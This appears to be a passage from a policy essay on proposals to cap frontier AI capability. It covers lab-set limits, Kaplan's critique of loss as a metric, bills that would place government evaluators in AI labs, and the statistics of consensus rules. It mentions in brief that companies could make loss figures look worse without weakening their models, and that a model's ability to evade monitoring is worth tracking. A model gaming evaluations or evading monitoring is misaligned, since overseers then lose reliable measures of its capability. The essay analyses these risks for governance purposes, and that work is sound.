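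The proposal is incomplete as a way to reach one decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

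The most important gap is who judges the safeguards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's plan, in which each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. If each lab decided for itself whether it had reached the milestone, the most optimistic lab would cross first, as in the unilateralist's curse. The labs would therefore need a common judge, or at least a vote, to decide when a lab has reached it.

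Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

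Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their models' loss look worse without weakening the models, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

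Relying on loss alone would give every company the same blind spot. Using more measures would reduce that risk but could stop more harmless models. Suppose each of four measures has an independent 15.9 percent chance of missing a dangerous model and the same chance of flagging a harmless one. If any one measure can trigger the limit, it will let through only 0.06 percent of dangerous models but stop about half of harmless ones. Requiring two of the four would let through 1.4 percent of dangerous models and stop 12 percent of harmless ones.

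### Bills in Congress and a demand for scientific consensus

Legislation could provide the judge that the companies' proposal lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two proposals, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei also wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, along with testing, auditing and limits on the speed of AI development.

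The two provisions would work best together. Without inside access, a regulator that approves models could be left dependent on what developers choose to report. It would also need the power to refuse approval, because access alone would only improve its warnings. The number of independent estimates would still depend on how the regulator worked. If one office wrote one assessment of each model, American developers would in effect have a single assessor, even though they had not merged. The regulator could avoid this by asking several institutes to assess each model with different tests. Neither provision would by itself stop a foreign developer from publishing weights.

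The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stricter rule: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientists would therefore provide the estimates, and development would need both their agreement and the public's. The short statement doesn't say who would count as a scientist or how much agreement would be enough.

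The larger the required majority, the more valuable a step must be to win approval. With many assessors and independent errors, the share who approve a step will be close to F(V*), the probability that one assessor judges it good. A simple majority will approve any step with a positive value. For 90 percent to approve, V* must be above 1.28, and for 95 percent it must be above 1.64. About 84 percent of a very large group would approve a step worth +1, so a 90 percent rule would block it every time, and adding more scientists would not change that.

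Better evidence would make consensus easier to reach. If the scientists' errors were half as large, about 98 percent would approve a step worth +1, the same share that would approve a step worth +2 with the original errors. But scientists who all relied on the same misleading tests could also reach 98 percent agreement on a harmful step. A consensus rule would therefore need to specify how varied the evidence must be, as well as how many scientists must agree.
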